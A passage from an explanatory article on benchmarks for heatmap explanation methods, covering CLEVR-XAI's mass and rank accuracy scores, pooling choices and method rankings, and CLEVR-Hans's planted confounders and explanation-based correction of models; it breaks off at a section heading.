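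Neither score measures faithfulness directly. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), again including Samek, used CLEVR-XAI to compare and tune heatmap methods in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They class both scores as localisation metrics, which measure how well an explanation locates the object of interest, and treat faithfulness metrics as a separate category.

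### Three colour channels, one score per pixel

Most heatmap methods score each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, and some of these scores can be negative. The masks record only location, so the researchers had to merge the three scores into one. The merged score also had to be non-negative, because mass accuracy is a share and negative scores could push it above 1. With 3 units inside the mask and −1 outside, for example, it would be 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5.

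This merging step is called pooling, and there is no consensus on how to do it. The first version of the benchmark compared six rules. The table shows the result of each rule for a pixel with the scores 2, −3 and 0.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| max-norm | largest absolute value | 3 |
| l1-norm | sum of the absolute values | 5 |
| l2-norm | square root of the sum of squares | 3.6 |
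| l2-norm-sq | sum of squares | 13 |
| sum,abs | absolute value of the sum | 1 |
| sum,pos | the sum, or 0 if it is negative | 0 |

The full benchmark adds four variants that set negative scores to zero before pooling.

The choice of rule can change the mass accuracy considerably, especially if the rule squares the scores. Suppose a heatmap has a relevance of 3 inside the mask and 1 outside, which gives a mass accuracy of 3/4 = 0.75. Squaring the values raises it to 9/10 = 0.90, although the network and the heatmap method are the same. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest relevance, so it lowers the score if that relevance is in the wrong place. With a relevance of 1 inside and 3 outside, the mass accuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Rank accuracy stays the same, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

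The effect on real heatmaps is just as large. For correctly answered questions with a target object of above-average size, Osman and colleagues report that switching the pooling rule from l2-norm to l2-norm-sq raised the mean mass accuracy of the three methods they tested from 0.64 to 0.85, from 0.53 to 0.78 and from 0.23 to 0.41. The mean rank accuracies were identical under the two rules. The order of the methods didn't change, but the 0.85 is the mean share of relevance on the target object after squaring.

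In the full benchmark, Arras and colleagues report each method with the pooling rule that gave it the highest score. For mass accuracy, this was usually a rule that squares, which raises the score when the heatmap is already stronger inside the target region. Grad-CAM produces only one score per pixel, so it had no channels to pool and its scores were not squared. The plain gradient was squared twice, first in the method's best variant and again in pooling. That would turn a ratio of 3 to 1 into 81 to 1, and a mass accuracy of 0.75 into 0.99. Rank accuracy is therefore safer for comparing methods that use different pooling rules.

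### What an uninformative heatmap scores

The mask in the 100-pixel example was large relative to the image. The real images have 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, and the average target object of a simple question covers only 428 of them. A uniform heatmap would therefore have a mean mass accuracy of 428/16,384, or about 0.03. The same calculation works for the other masks, whose average sizes Arras and colleagues list in their appendix. Pooling does not change the result, because equal values remain equal after squaring.

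A more demanding baseline is a heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over all the objects and gives none to the background. It would show where the objects are but contain no information about the question.

| Mask | Mean number of objects | Mean number of pixels | Uniform over the image | Uniform over all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Object | 1 | 428 | 0.03 | about 0.16 |
| Unique | 2.0 | 837 | 0.05 | about 0.32 |
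| Unique First-non-empty | 2.5 | 1,042 | 0.06 | about 0.39 |
| Union | 4.8 | 1,958 | 0.12 | about 0.74 |
| All Objects | 6.5 | 2,650 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Most figures in the last column are approximate because they come from dividing one average by another. With random tie-breaking, each heatmap's expected rank accuracy would equal its mass accuracy.

The baselines also depend on the size of the target. The visible part of a target object in a simple question ranges from 40 to 2,040 pixels, so the score of a uniform heatmap ranges from 0.002 to 0.12. Targets that CLEVR classes as small average 189 pixels and large ones 679, which gives scores of 0.01 and 0.04. A method may therefore score slightly higher on large objects without being any better at finding them. When Osman and colleagues kept only targets of above-average size, mean mass accuracy rose by between 0.05 and 0.12. The higher baseline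 accounts for only a small part of this gain, which they attribute to large objects being easier for the network to identify.

The wide masks make it hard to tell whether a heatmap reflects the question. A heatmap that marks every object equally, whatever the question, could score about 0.74 on the Union mask, so a score of 0.80 there would be weak evidence that a method had picked out the relevant objects. On the Single Object mask, 0.80 would be five times this baseline's score. The methods that Arras and colleagues tested had mean mass accuracies between 0.09 and 0.85 on that mask, so the weakest did better than a uniform heatmap but worse than the equal-marking baseline.

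## CLEVR-XAI: which heatmap methods scored well, and what the scores prove

Arras and colleagues used their masks to compare ten heatmap methods on one trained network. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) came first and Grad-CAM last. Grad-CAM had done well in earlier tests of a different kind, and some of the methods that did well here had failed them, so the results started a dispute about what such a score can prove.

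The network was a Relation Network, a design for answering questions about how objects relate to each other. Four convolutional layers apply small learned filters across the image to produce a coarse grid of features. An LSTM turns the question into a list of numbers. The network then forms every pair of grid cells, attaches the question's numbers to each pair, processes all pairs in the same way and adds up the results. A final classifier scores each of the 28 possible answers.

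Arras and colleagues chose this design because it was among the best on CLEVR at the time and contains only common components. They rebuilt it because its inventors had not released their code. Their version answered 93.3 percent of the CLEVR test questions correctly, compared with the original's published 95.5 percent. It reached 98.2 percent on the simple CLEVR-XAI questions and 93.3 percent on the complex ones, but only 72.2 percent on the hardest type of counting question.

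### How the methods compute relevance

All the methods start from the network's score for its own answer, but they differ in how they trace that score back to the image.

The plain gradient of a pixel is the rate at which the answer's score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel. Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

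Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image that contains no information, such as a black one. It fades the baseline into the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

`R_i = (x_i − x'_i) × average gradient of pixel i`

Here `x_i` is the value in the real image and `x'_i` the value in the baseline. The relevances of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two images.

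Guided Backpropagation is a modified gradient. Many units in a network output zero unless their input is positive, and the ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if it was active for the image. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradient values to zero at each of these units. Deconvnet, an older method, removes the negative values but ignores whether the unit was active.

LRP takes the answer's score as the output's relevance. Going backwards layer by layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The rule that worked best in the hidden layers counts only positive contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6, 2 and −3, the three sources get 10 × 6/8 = 7.5, 10 × 2/8 = 2.5, and 0. Under an alternative rule that keeps the negative contribution, they would get 12, 4 and −6. Excitation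 Backprop, which another group developed, is equivalent to LRP with the positive-only rule in every layer.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces 24 feature maps in this network. Each map shows where in the image a certain feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get its weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

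### The scores

The table gives mean mass and rank accuracies on correctly answered simple questions. The first four columns use the mask of the single target object, and the last uses the mask of all objects.

| Method | Mass | Mass, very confident answers | Mass, targets over 1,000 pixels | Rank | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
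| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad (a variant of SmoothGrad) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
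| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A heatmap that marked every object equally would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16 on the target. Most methods score far above that, so their heatmaps depend on the question. LRP has the highest mass accuracy and the highest rank accuracy. Integrated Gradients scores higher than Guided Backpropagation on mass accuracy, but the two are level on rank accuracy.

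Arras and colleagues found much the same order on complex questions, from which they excluded counting questions. When the mask covered the objects that the question refers to individually, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.45 for the plain gradient and 0.15 for Grad-CAM.

Target size strongly affects the scores. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's score rises from 0.49 to 0.82, overtaking Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The higher baseline for large targets again explains little of the rise. The middle of the ranking therefore depends on how many small objects the test contains.

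Confidence has a smaller effect. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and the plain gradient's from 0.49 to 0.51. Arras and colleagues conclude that the score depends on the network's confidence and the question's difficulty as well as the method's quality. They suggest that a less confident network may spread relevance over several objects, in which case a heatmap that correctly shows this would score lower.

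Different methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same question. For "What is the material of the large ball?", which the network answered correctly and with great confidence, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.98, the plain gradient 0.25 and SmoothGrad 0.03. The plain gradient is the exact derivative of the network's output, so its low score doesn't make it wrong. The score shows only that the output is most sensitive to pixels outside the target.

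### A black baseline and a coarse grid

Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a uniform grey baseline, the mean colour of the training images. With the black baseline that the method's inventors used, mass accuracy and rank accuracy were both only 0.27.

The formula suggests why. A ground pixel with a value of 0.5 and an average gradient of 0.02 would have a relevance of (0.5 − 0) × 0.02 = 0.01 when measured from black, but zero when measured from a grey of 0.5. The ground fills about 84 percent of an average CLEVR-XAI image, so even small amounts of relevance per pixel add up.

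This also weakens one of the method's best results, that 97 percent of the relevance falls inside the mask of all objects. If the baseline nearly matches the ground, the relevance on the ground will be nearly zero whatever the network computes. The score of 0.71 on the target is better evidence, because the choice of baseline gives no information about which object the question refers to.

Grad-CAM has a different handicap, which is its low resolution. With the filter settings that Arras and colleagues give, the four convolutional layers shrink an image of 128 × 128 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7. Each cell covers about 330 pixels, while a small target object covers 189 on average. If only one cell were active and it lay exactly over a small square object, a little under 40 percent of the relevance would fall on the object after smooth enlargement. Even an ideal Grad-CAM heatmap would therefore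 score badly on a question about a small object.

The coarse grid doesn't explain a mean of 0.09, because the same calculation gives about 0.66 for a target of average size. Arras and colleagues blame averaging the gradient, which dilutes its information. The structure of the Relation Network probably makes this worse. The question joins the image features only after the last convolutional layer, so the feature maps are identical for every question about an image. Grad-CAM can give more weight to a map that responds to metal, for example, but it then highlights metal wherever it occurs. Its low score may be a poor guide to its performance on networks in which the question influences earlier layers.

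### The conflict with randomisation and retraining tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test that needs no masks. A network's parameters encode what it learned, so an explanation should change when they change. The tester replaces the trained parameters with random ones, either progressively through the whole network or in one layer at a time, and compares the heatmaps before and after. In a second version, the tester retrains the network on shuffled labels. If the heatmap stays much the same, it doesn't reflect anything the network learned.

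Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues found "exactly the opposite" on CLEVR-XAI. They suspect that the randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to compare methods precisely, and prone to artefacts because they alter the network. CLEVR-XAI leaves the network and the type of image unchanged.

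The CLEVR-XAI scores also conflict with results from Remove and Retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training image with an average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. A good heatmap should cause a larger fall than a random choice of pixels. Arras and colleagues report that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random on this test. They object that the new network is not the one the heatmaps explain. Retraining avoids showing a network unfamiliar images, but the new network may learn to use other cues. For instance, if a heatmap marks a sphere perfectly, the blanked pixels form a disc, and the new network can still identify the shape from that.

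A third objection comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who argued in 2020 that LRP and several related methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produce heatmaps that don't depend on the parameters of a network's higher layers. Arras and colleagues answer that they saw no such problem in a 12-layer network, and that the effect may dominate only in very deep ones. Results from the Relation Network partly support them. Since the question enters above the convolutional layers, a heatmap that ignored everything above them would be the same for every question about an image, and could not put 85 percent of its relevance on the target each time. LRP's heatmaps could still be insensitive to some of the higher parameters, such as those of the final classifier.

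Later work has mostly weakened the case for the randomisation tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that their outcome depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, and different networks were trained to respond to different objects. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the tests gave no reason to prefer one over the other. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. It cites Integrated Gradients, which failed when the testers discarded the signs of the relevance scores and passed when they kept them. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still repeats the original verdict that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are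 independent of the network's parameters.

The opposite rankings don't strictly contradict each other. A randomisation test can detect a heatmap that would look the same for an untrained network, but it can't show that a heatmap that changes is correct. CLEVR-XAI measures whether the relevance is on the objects that the program uses. Grad-CAM can depend heavily on the parameters and still be too blurred to single out a small sphere. The disagreement also partly reflects the networks tested, since most of the earlier tests used classifiers of ordinary photographs. Randomising the Relation Network and scoring its heatmaps again would be a more direct comparison.

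### Tuning, and LRP's home advantage

Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the best score, using the same questions to choose the variant and to score it. Machine-learning researchers normally use separate data for these two steps. Overfitting is probably a minor worry here, because there were nearly 40,000 questions and the chosen settings also did well on the complex ones. The scores are still optimistic for ordinary use, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, because a user has no masks to tune with. At the settings its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy, about level with the plain gradient.

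A deeper problem is that tuning selects the variant that puts the most relevance on the target. That variant is the most faithful one only if the network used only the target. If the network also used a neighbouring object, tuning would favour a variant that understates that object's role.

LRP's first place deserves extra scrutiny because Samek, one of the three creators of CLEVR-XAI, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. The tuning doesn't seem to have favoured LRP unfairly. SmoothGrad's listed settings allow 80 combinations before pooling, many more than LRP had, and Excitation Backprop scored 0.80 with a single configuration. The choice of network may have helped LRP more than the tuning did, because LRP needs a rule for each type of layer and Arras and colleagues deliberately chose a network made of standard layers.

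Pahde and colleagues point out that two networks can compute exactly the same function with differently arranged layers and still get very different LRP heatmaps. Plain gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function. The usual remedy is to merge certain layers into their neighbours before applying LRP, without changing what the network computes. Pahde and colleagues tested this on several architectures, including the Relation Network with CLEVR-XAI, and found that it generally helped, although the effect varied with the measure of quality. Arras and colleagues had found no gain in accuracy from merging layers. For judging faithfulness, the size of the gain matters less than the fact that LRP heatmaps can depend on how the layers are arranged.

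### When a correct heatmap gets a bad score

The masks leave out shadows. Arras and colleagues concede that the network could use an object's shadow to answer some questions, especially about shape. A heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower for the relevance it placed on the shadow. The researchers kept the shadows to make the images realistic, and they argue that the frequent overlap between objects forces the network to rely on the objects themselves.

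Shortcuts are a more general case of the same problem. Arras and colleagues recognise it for wrong answers, which they exclude from the scores. In one of their examples, the question is about the colour of a yellow rubber ball. The network's answer was "brown", and every method had a mass accuracy of 0.0 on the ball. The researchers conclude that the network used a small brown cylinder instead. If so, the heatmaps were correct but got the lowest possible score.

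The interpretation of another wrong answer depends heavily on the choice of method. The question is about a small purple cube, and the researchers infer that the network used a large blue one. LRP placed 37 percent of its relevance on the purple cube, but the plain gradient placed 94 percent there, which would suggest that the network used the correct object and misjudged its colour.

Excluding wrong answers still leaves correct answers that the network reached by a different rule. One example is the rightmost-cube network answering "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" The mask for this question covers the yellow sphere and the cyan cube. The table compares three possible heatmaps.

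| Where the relevance lies | Faithful to the rightmost-cube network? | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the red cube, half on the cyan cube | yes, if it compares the two cubes | 0.50 |
| All on the cyan cube | yes, if only the chosen cube affects the score | 1.00 |
| Half on the yellow sphere, half on the cyan cube | no | 1.00 |

The benchmark can thus give a faithful heatmap a reduced score and a false one a perfect score. The middle row shows a less obvious failure, in which a shortcut that skips the sphere can go unnoticed because mass accuracy doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving out an object in the mask. Rank accuracy would be better at detecting this omission, because the heatmap misses all the sphere's pixels.

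The scores on simple questions, which leave less room for such shortcuts, are therefore the more trustworthy part of the benchmark.

### The colour-question check

Arras and colleagues anticipated the objection that the network might not rely on the target, and they answered it using questions about colour. An object's shadow or surroundings may reveal its shape, but its colour is visible only on the object itself, so they say one can safely expect the relevance for these questions to be on the target. They repeated the tuning on colour questions alone and compared the results with those for all simple questions.

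| Method | All simple questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The mass accuracies barely changed for the three best methods. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses mainly on the target whatever the question, so the target is a valid mask.

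The CLEVR generator balances colours, so a network that didn't use the target's pixels would name the right colour about one time in eight. This network answers 98 percent of simple questions correctly, so it must use the target to answer colour questions. We can conclude this from the scene and the accuracy, without the heatmaps, but the network may also use other objects.

The extension to shape, size and material is circular. Similar heatmap scores show that the network relies on similar pixels only if the heatmaps are faithful, which the benchmark is meant to test. If the network used shadows to identify shape but LRP still highlighted the objects, the scores for the two sets of questions would be just as close.

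The check has some value, because a clear drop in scores outside the colour questions would have meant that either the masks or the methods were flawed. The lack of a clear drop is compatible with valid masks and reasonably faithful methods, but also with methods that miss the same things the masks leave out. Rendering the scenes without shadows and measuring the network's accuracy would separate these possibilities without any heatmap.

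For colour questions, CLEVR-XAI gives fairly good evidence against methods with very low scores, although a coarse grid can also lower a method's score. Grad-CAM's heatmaps placed 91 percent of the relevance outside the target, which the network must have used. The evidence for high-scoring methods is weaker. LRP's score of 0.87 shows that it can find an object the network used, but not that it would reveal a shadow or a second object if the network had used one.

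### Later uses, and the move to transformers

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) keeps the CLEVR-XAI images but replaces the questions with a single task, deciding whether metal or rubber dominates the scene. The questions wouldn't work for a network that receives only the image, because it has no information about which object a question concerns. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reached 91.5 percent accuracy on the new task. Since every object could matter, the paper scores the heatmaps with the mask of all objects. The table shows these results beside those of Arras and colleagues for the same type of mask.

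| Method | Relation Network, simple questions | ResNet-18, dominant material |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 0.151 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 0.169 |
| Gradient | 0.66 | 0.162 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.151 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.16 | 0.154 |

On the ResNet-18, every method scores close to a random heatmap. Katakam used a different network and task, chose a black baseline for Integrated Gradients and didn't square the relevance scores, all of which could contribute. In his perturbation test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and the random heatmap had identical scores. Whatever the cause, a method's score on one network is weak evidence of its score on another.

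Katakam's proposal includes a map of the pixels to which the network is most sensitive on average over the training images. This map beat Integrated Gradients by 37 percent on a measure of overlap with the objects, but Integrated Gradients scored below the random heatmap on that measure. The map is also the same for every image, so it can't explain any single answer. The study didn't include LRP, so it doesn't independently test LRP's lead.

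Other researchers have used the two scores without the CLEVR-XAI images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies rank accuracy to masks drawn by experts, and states that the score measures only agreement with the marked region. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compares both scores for models whose explanations are aligned or misaligned with the masks. Some combinations of model and method showed visible differences, including Integrated Gradients on a vision transformer. The scores therefore depend on both the model and the method, so a ranking of methods alone is incomplete.

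This matters because transformers, which relate all parts of an input to each other through attention, now dominate computer vision. Results on CLEVR-XAI images still seem to come only from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer-based architectures and concluded that evaluations need to take the architecture into account. LRP ranked first on a Relation Network, but it may not do so on a vision transformer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) extended LRP to transformers in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, but they tested it on text, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject.

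The nearest equivalent with images and questions comes from Belsare and colleagues, who applied mass accuracy to transformers on their generated grids. They compared the model that counts all red squares and ignores the blue circle with one they trained to use spatial relations. The two models follow different rules, so a faithful method should produce clearly different heatmaps. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, had a mass accuracy of about 0.44 for both. MultiSHAP, which estimates the joint effect of image regions and words, scored 0.62 for the model that uses relations and 0.69 for the one with the shortcut.

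Belsare and colleagues count both results as failures. That seems fair for MultiViz, because its heatmaps also hardly overlapped with the relevant objects. MultiSHAP's higher score for the shortcut may be partly due to the measure, mass accuracy. On grids where all red squares are on the correct side, a faithful heatmap of the shortcut lies entirely on those squares. The mask includes all of them, so the heatmap gets a perfect 1.0 even though it leaves out the blue circle.

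## CLEVR-Hans: can an explanation reveal a planted false cue?

We cannot be sure which rule the network in CLEVR-XAI learned, so a low score may be due to either the heatmap or the network. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting a confounder in the training data. If the trained model relies on the confounder, a faithful explanation should reveal that reliance. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting built the CLEVR-Hans dataset to try this in *Right for the Right Concept* (2021). They also tested whether feedback on the explanations can train a model to stop using the confounder.

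### Three classes and two planted cues

CLEVR-Hans uses CLEVR's generator but has no questions. The model classifies each image, and the correct class depends on which objects the scene contains. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

| Class | Labelling rule | Confounder in training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has a random colour |
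| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none | no change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. An image may contain part of another class's combination, such as a large cylinder in class 3, but not all of it. A model that relies on a confounder should do well on the validation images, which share it, and worse on the test images.

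CLEVR-Hans7 has these three classes and four more, some of which involve counting and position. In one, a small cyan object stands in front of two red objects, and during training the cyan object is always a cube. Another class has three spheres in the left half of the image. A tenth of its images also have three metal cylinders in the right half, which is the rule for a different class. These images therefore satisfy two rules but have only one label.

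Grey is a false cue only because the dataset's designers decided it was. The rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits every training image of class 1, and those images give no evidence that the colour is irrelevant. The dataset's repository, *CLEVR Hans* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting), has two files of class rules, one with the confounders for the training and validation images and one without them for the test images. It is unclear which file the generator used to keep each class's combination out of the other classes' training images. If it used the one with the confounders, some training images of classes 2 and 3 may contain a large red cube and a large cylinder, which would contradict the intended rule. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), a later study that used the dataset, gives the grey version as the rule for class 1.

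### Colour and shape in the same pixels

In many earlier datasets with planted confounders, the confounder occupies its own region of the image. Decoy-MNIST, for example, puts a spot in the corner of each handwritten-digit image. If a network uses the spot, a heatmap can reveal this by highlighting the corner, as it could highlight the cross in the X-ray example.

A heatmap doesn't reveal the confounder if it is a property of the relevant object. Stammer and colleagues show this with ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour during training and the colours change in the test. A simple network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 23 percent on the test images. It classified a zero in the colour of the nines as a nine. The Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the digit, which is the right place to look, but the digit's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so the heatmap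 couldn't show which of them the network had used.

The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans3 poses the same problem. One network might identify class 1 by a large cube and a large cylinder, while another also requires the cube to be grey. On a training image of class 1, a faithful heatmap for either network could highlight exactly these two objects. With a CLEVR-XAI mask over the objects, both heatmaps would have a mass accuracy of 1.0. Separate scores for the red, green and blue channels wouldn't clearly distinguish the two networks, because shape information also reaches them through these channels.

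### A table of attributes

Stammer and colleagues therefore built a neuro-symbolic model, which combines neural networks with human-readable symbols. Its first part, slot attention, turns the image into a table of objects. A convolutional network produces a grid of image features, and ten "slots" compete for these features over three rounds until, ideally, each object has its own slot. The model then predicts the attributes and position of the object in each slot. The table has a row for each slot and a column for each attribute value, so the "grey" column contains 1 for a grey object and 0 for any other.

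The second part is a Set Transformer, a network for collections whose order doesn't matter, which assigns the class from the table alone. To explain its output, the researchers apply Integrated Gradients to the table, with a table of zeros as the baseline, and discard negative scores. Each attribute of each object gets its own relevance score, so the explanation can separate "grey" from "cube".

The table is readable because the researchers had already trained the slot-attention part on CLEVR images labeled with the correct attributes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that such thorough supervision hides whether a model would have learned concepts with the wrong meanings without it.

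Integrated Gradients gives no relevance to an entry that equals its baseline. Because the baseline is zero, the confounder can appear in the explanation only when a grey object is present. If a test image has a large red cube, the cube's "grey" entry is 0, so that entry's relevance is 0 for any model. The "red" entry might have a negative score, but the method discards negative scores. A model may therefore reject the image because the cube isn't grey, and the explanation won't show it.

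### How feedback enters the loss

In explanatory interactive learning, a user looks at the explanation of a prediction and can correct the explanation as well as the answer. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss with two parts:

`loss = classification error + λ × explanation error`

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. When the user gives feedback about what should matter, the explanation error is the squared difference between the explanation and the user's version, summed over all table entries and averaged over the images.

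Here is an invented example for a class 1 image. The user marks the attributes in the labelling rule with 1 and all other entries with 0. The example omits entries that are 0 in both the explanation and the feedback.

| Table entry | Explanation | Feedback | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube is large | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The cube is a cube | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The cube is grey | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
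| The cylinder is large | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The cylinder is a cylinder | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |

The total is 1.47, and more than half of it comes from "grey". Training can reduce this part of the loss by making the model's output depend less on that entry.

Stammer and colleagues simulated a user with full knowledge of the task rather than recruiting real users. The simulated user supplied the true class rules for the neuro-symbolic model. For comparison, they trained a convolutional network (CNN) based on ResNet and corrected its Grad-CAM heatmaps in the same way, with masks of the relevant objects as feedback.

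### Better heatmaps, same mistakes

The table shows the mean accuracy over five training runs, in percent.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| CNN, corrected with masks | 99.69 | 70.77 | 96.08 | 89.26 |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.55 | 81.71 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| Neuro-symbolic, corrected with class rules | 100.00 | 91.31 | 98.76 | 94.96 |

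On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the CNN's heatmaps made them focus more clearly on the relevant objects, but test accuracy hardly changed. A benchmark that scores heatmaps with object masks would give the corrected heatmaps a higher score, even though the network was still failing on the new colours. This is good evidence that a heatmap on the right objects doesn't rule out a confounder. On CLEVR-Hans7, the correction did raise test accuracy, by almost five percentage points.

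The uncorrected neuro-symbolic model also lost about 17 points between validation and test on CLEVR-Hans3. A model can learn a shortcut even from a readable table, since "grey" is one of the columns. In the published examples, the explanations assign relevance to confounding attributes, but a user would need to know the labelling rule to recognise "large grey cube" as a mistake.

All models had a smaller gap on CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the extra classes weaken the confounder, because more large grey cubes appear outside class 1 and grey becomes a less reliable sign of that class.

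### The network learned the grey cue but apparently not the metal one

Stammer and colleagues report that the CNN's main difficulty in CLEVR-Hans3 was the colour confounder in class 1, and that the material confounder in class 2 didn't appear to cause trouble. A simple calculation gives the accuracy each shortcut would produce, assuming that all eight colours are equally likely for the large cube in the test images, that half of the small spheres are metal, and that the model is wrong whenever the cue it requires is missing.

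| Cues the model requires | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grey cube | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Metal sphere | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 50% | 100% | 54.2% |

The CNN's score of 70.34 percent is very close to the prediction for a model that requires only the grey cube. The match may be partly luck, because a model that has to choose one of three classes can still pick class 1 when no class fits well. But the score is hard to reconcile with a model that strictly requires both cues.

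The neuro-symbolic model averaged 81.71 percent accuracy across the three classes but only 52.98 percent on class 1. The other two classes must therefore average about 96 percent, and class 2 must be at least 92 percent. This model, too, relied partly on grey, and it evidently did not need the metal sphere. The mean alone can't show this, because a model that required the metal sphere could have a similar mean.

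The metal cue may have had so little effect because, as Stammer and colleagues suggest, material is harder for a CNN to pick up than other features. Checking for a small sphere and a small cube is also often enough to distinguish the three classes, so a model doesn't need the metal cue to recognise class 2.

Planting a confounder therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. If a researcher assumed that the CNN used both cues, they would count an explanation that correctly omitted the sphere's material as a failure. The test images can prevent this mistake by showing which cue the model depends on. An explanation should then include grey for class 1, but it shouldn't give the sphere's material a decisive role for class 2. The material could still have a small influence that never changes the answer.

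### What the reduction in explanation error means

Stammer and colleagues also measured how far the symbolic explanations were from the true class rules. They added up the absolute differences over all table entries for each test image, then averaged these sums over the images. In the example above, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.5. Correction reduced the average error on CLEVR-Hans3 by 73 percent.

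| Class | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.57 | 2.37 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.58 | 1.09 | 76% |
| 3 | 3.81 | 0.68 | 82% |
| All | 4.99 | 1.37 | 73% |

This doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. If the uncorrected model used grey, a faithful explanation had to include grey and so differ from the true rule. The correction also trained the model to reduce almost exactly this difference, so we should expect a reduction. Much of the error must come from something other than the confounders, because class 3 had none and still began with an error of 3.81. In the invented example, removing grey entirely would still leave an error of 1.6, because the relevant attributes score below 1.

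The rise in test accuracy from 81.71 to 91.31 percent is better evidence that the model itself changed. But the simulated user had supplied the true class rules, which the training labels don't contain. The experiment shows that a model can learn the right rule from feedback on its explanations, but not that a user who didn't already know the rule could have found the error.

On CLEVR-Hans7, correction reduced the explanation error by 54 percent overall, but by only 29 percent for two classes that require counting. Stammer and colleagues think the Set Transformer may be poor at counting.

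### "Never grey"

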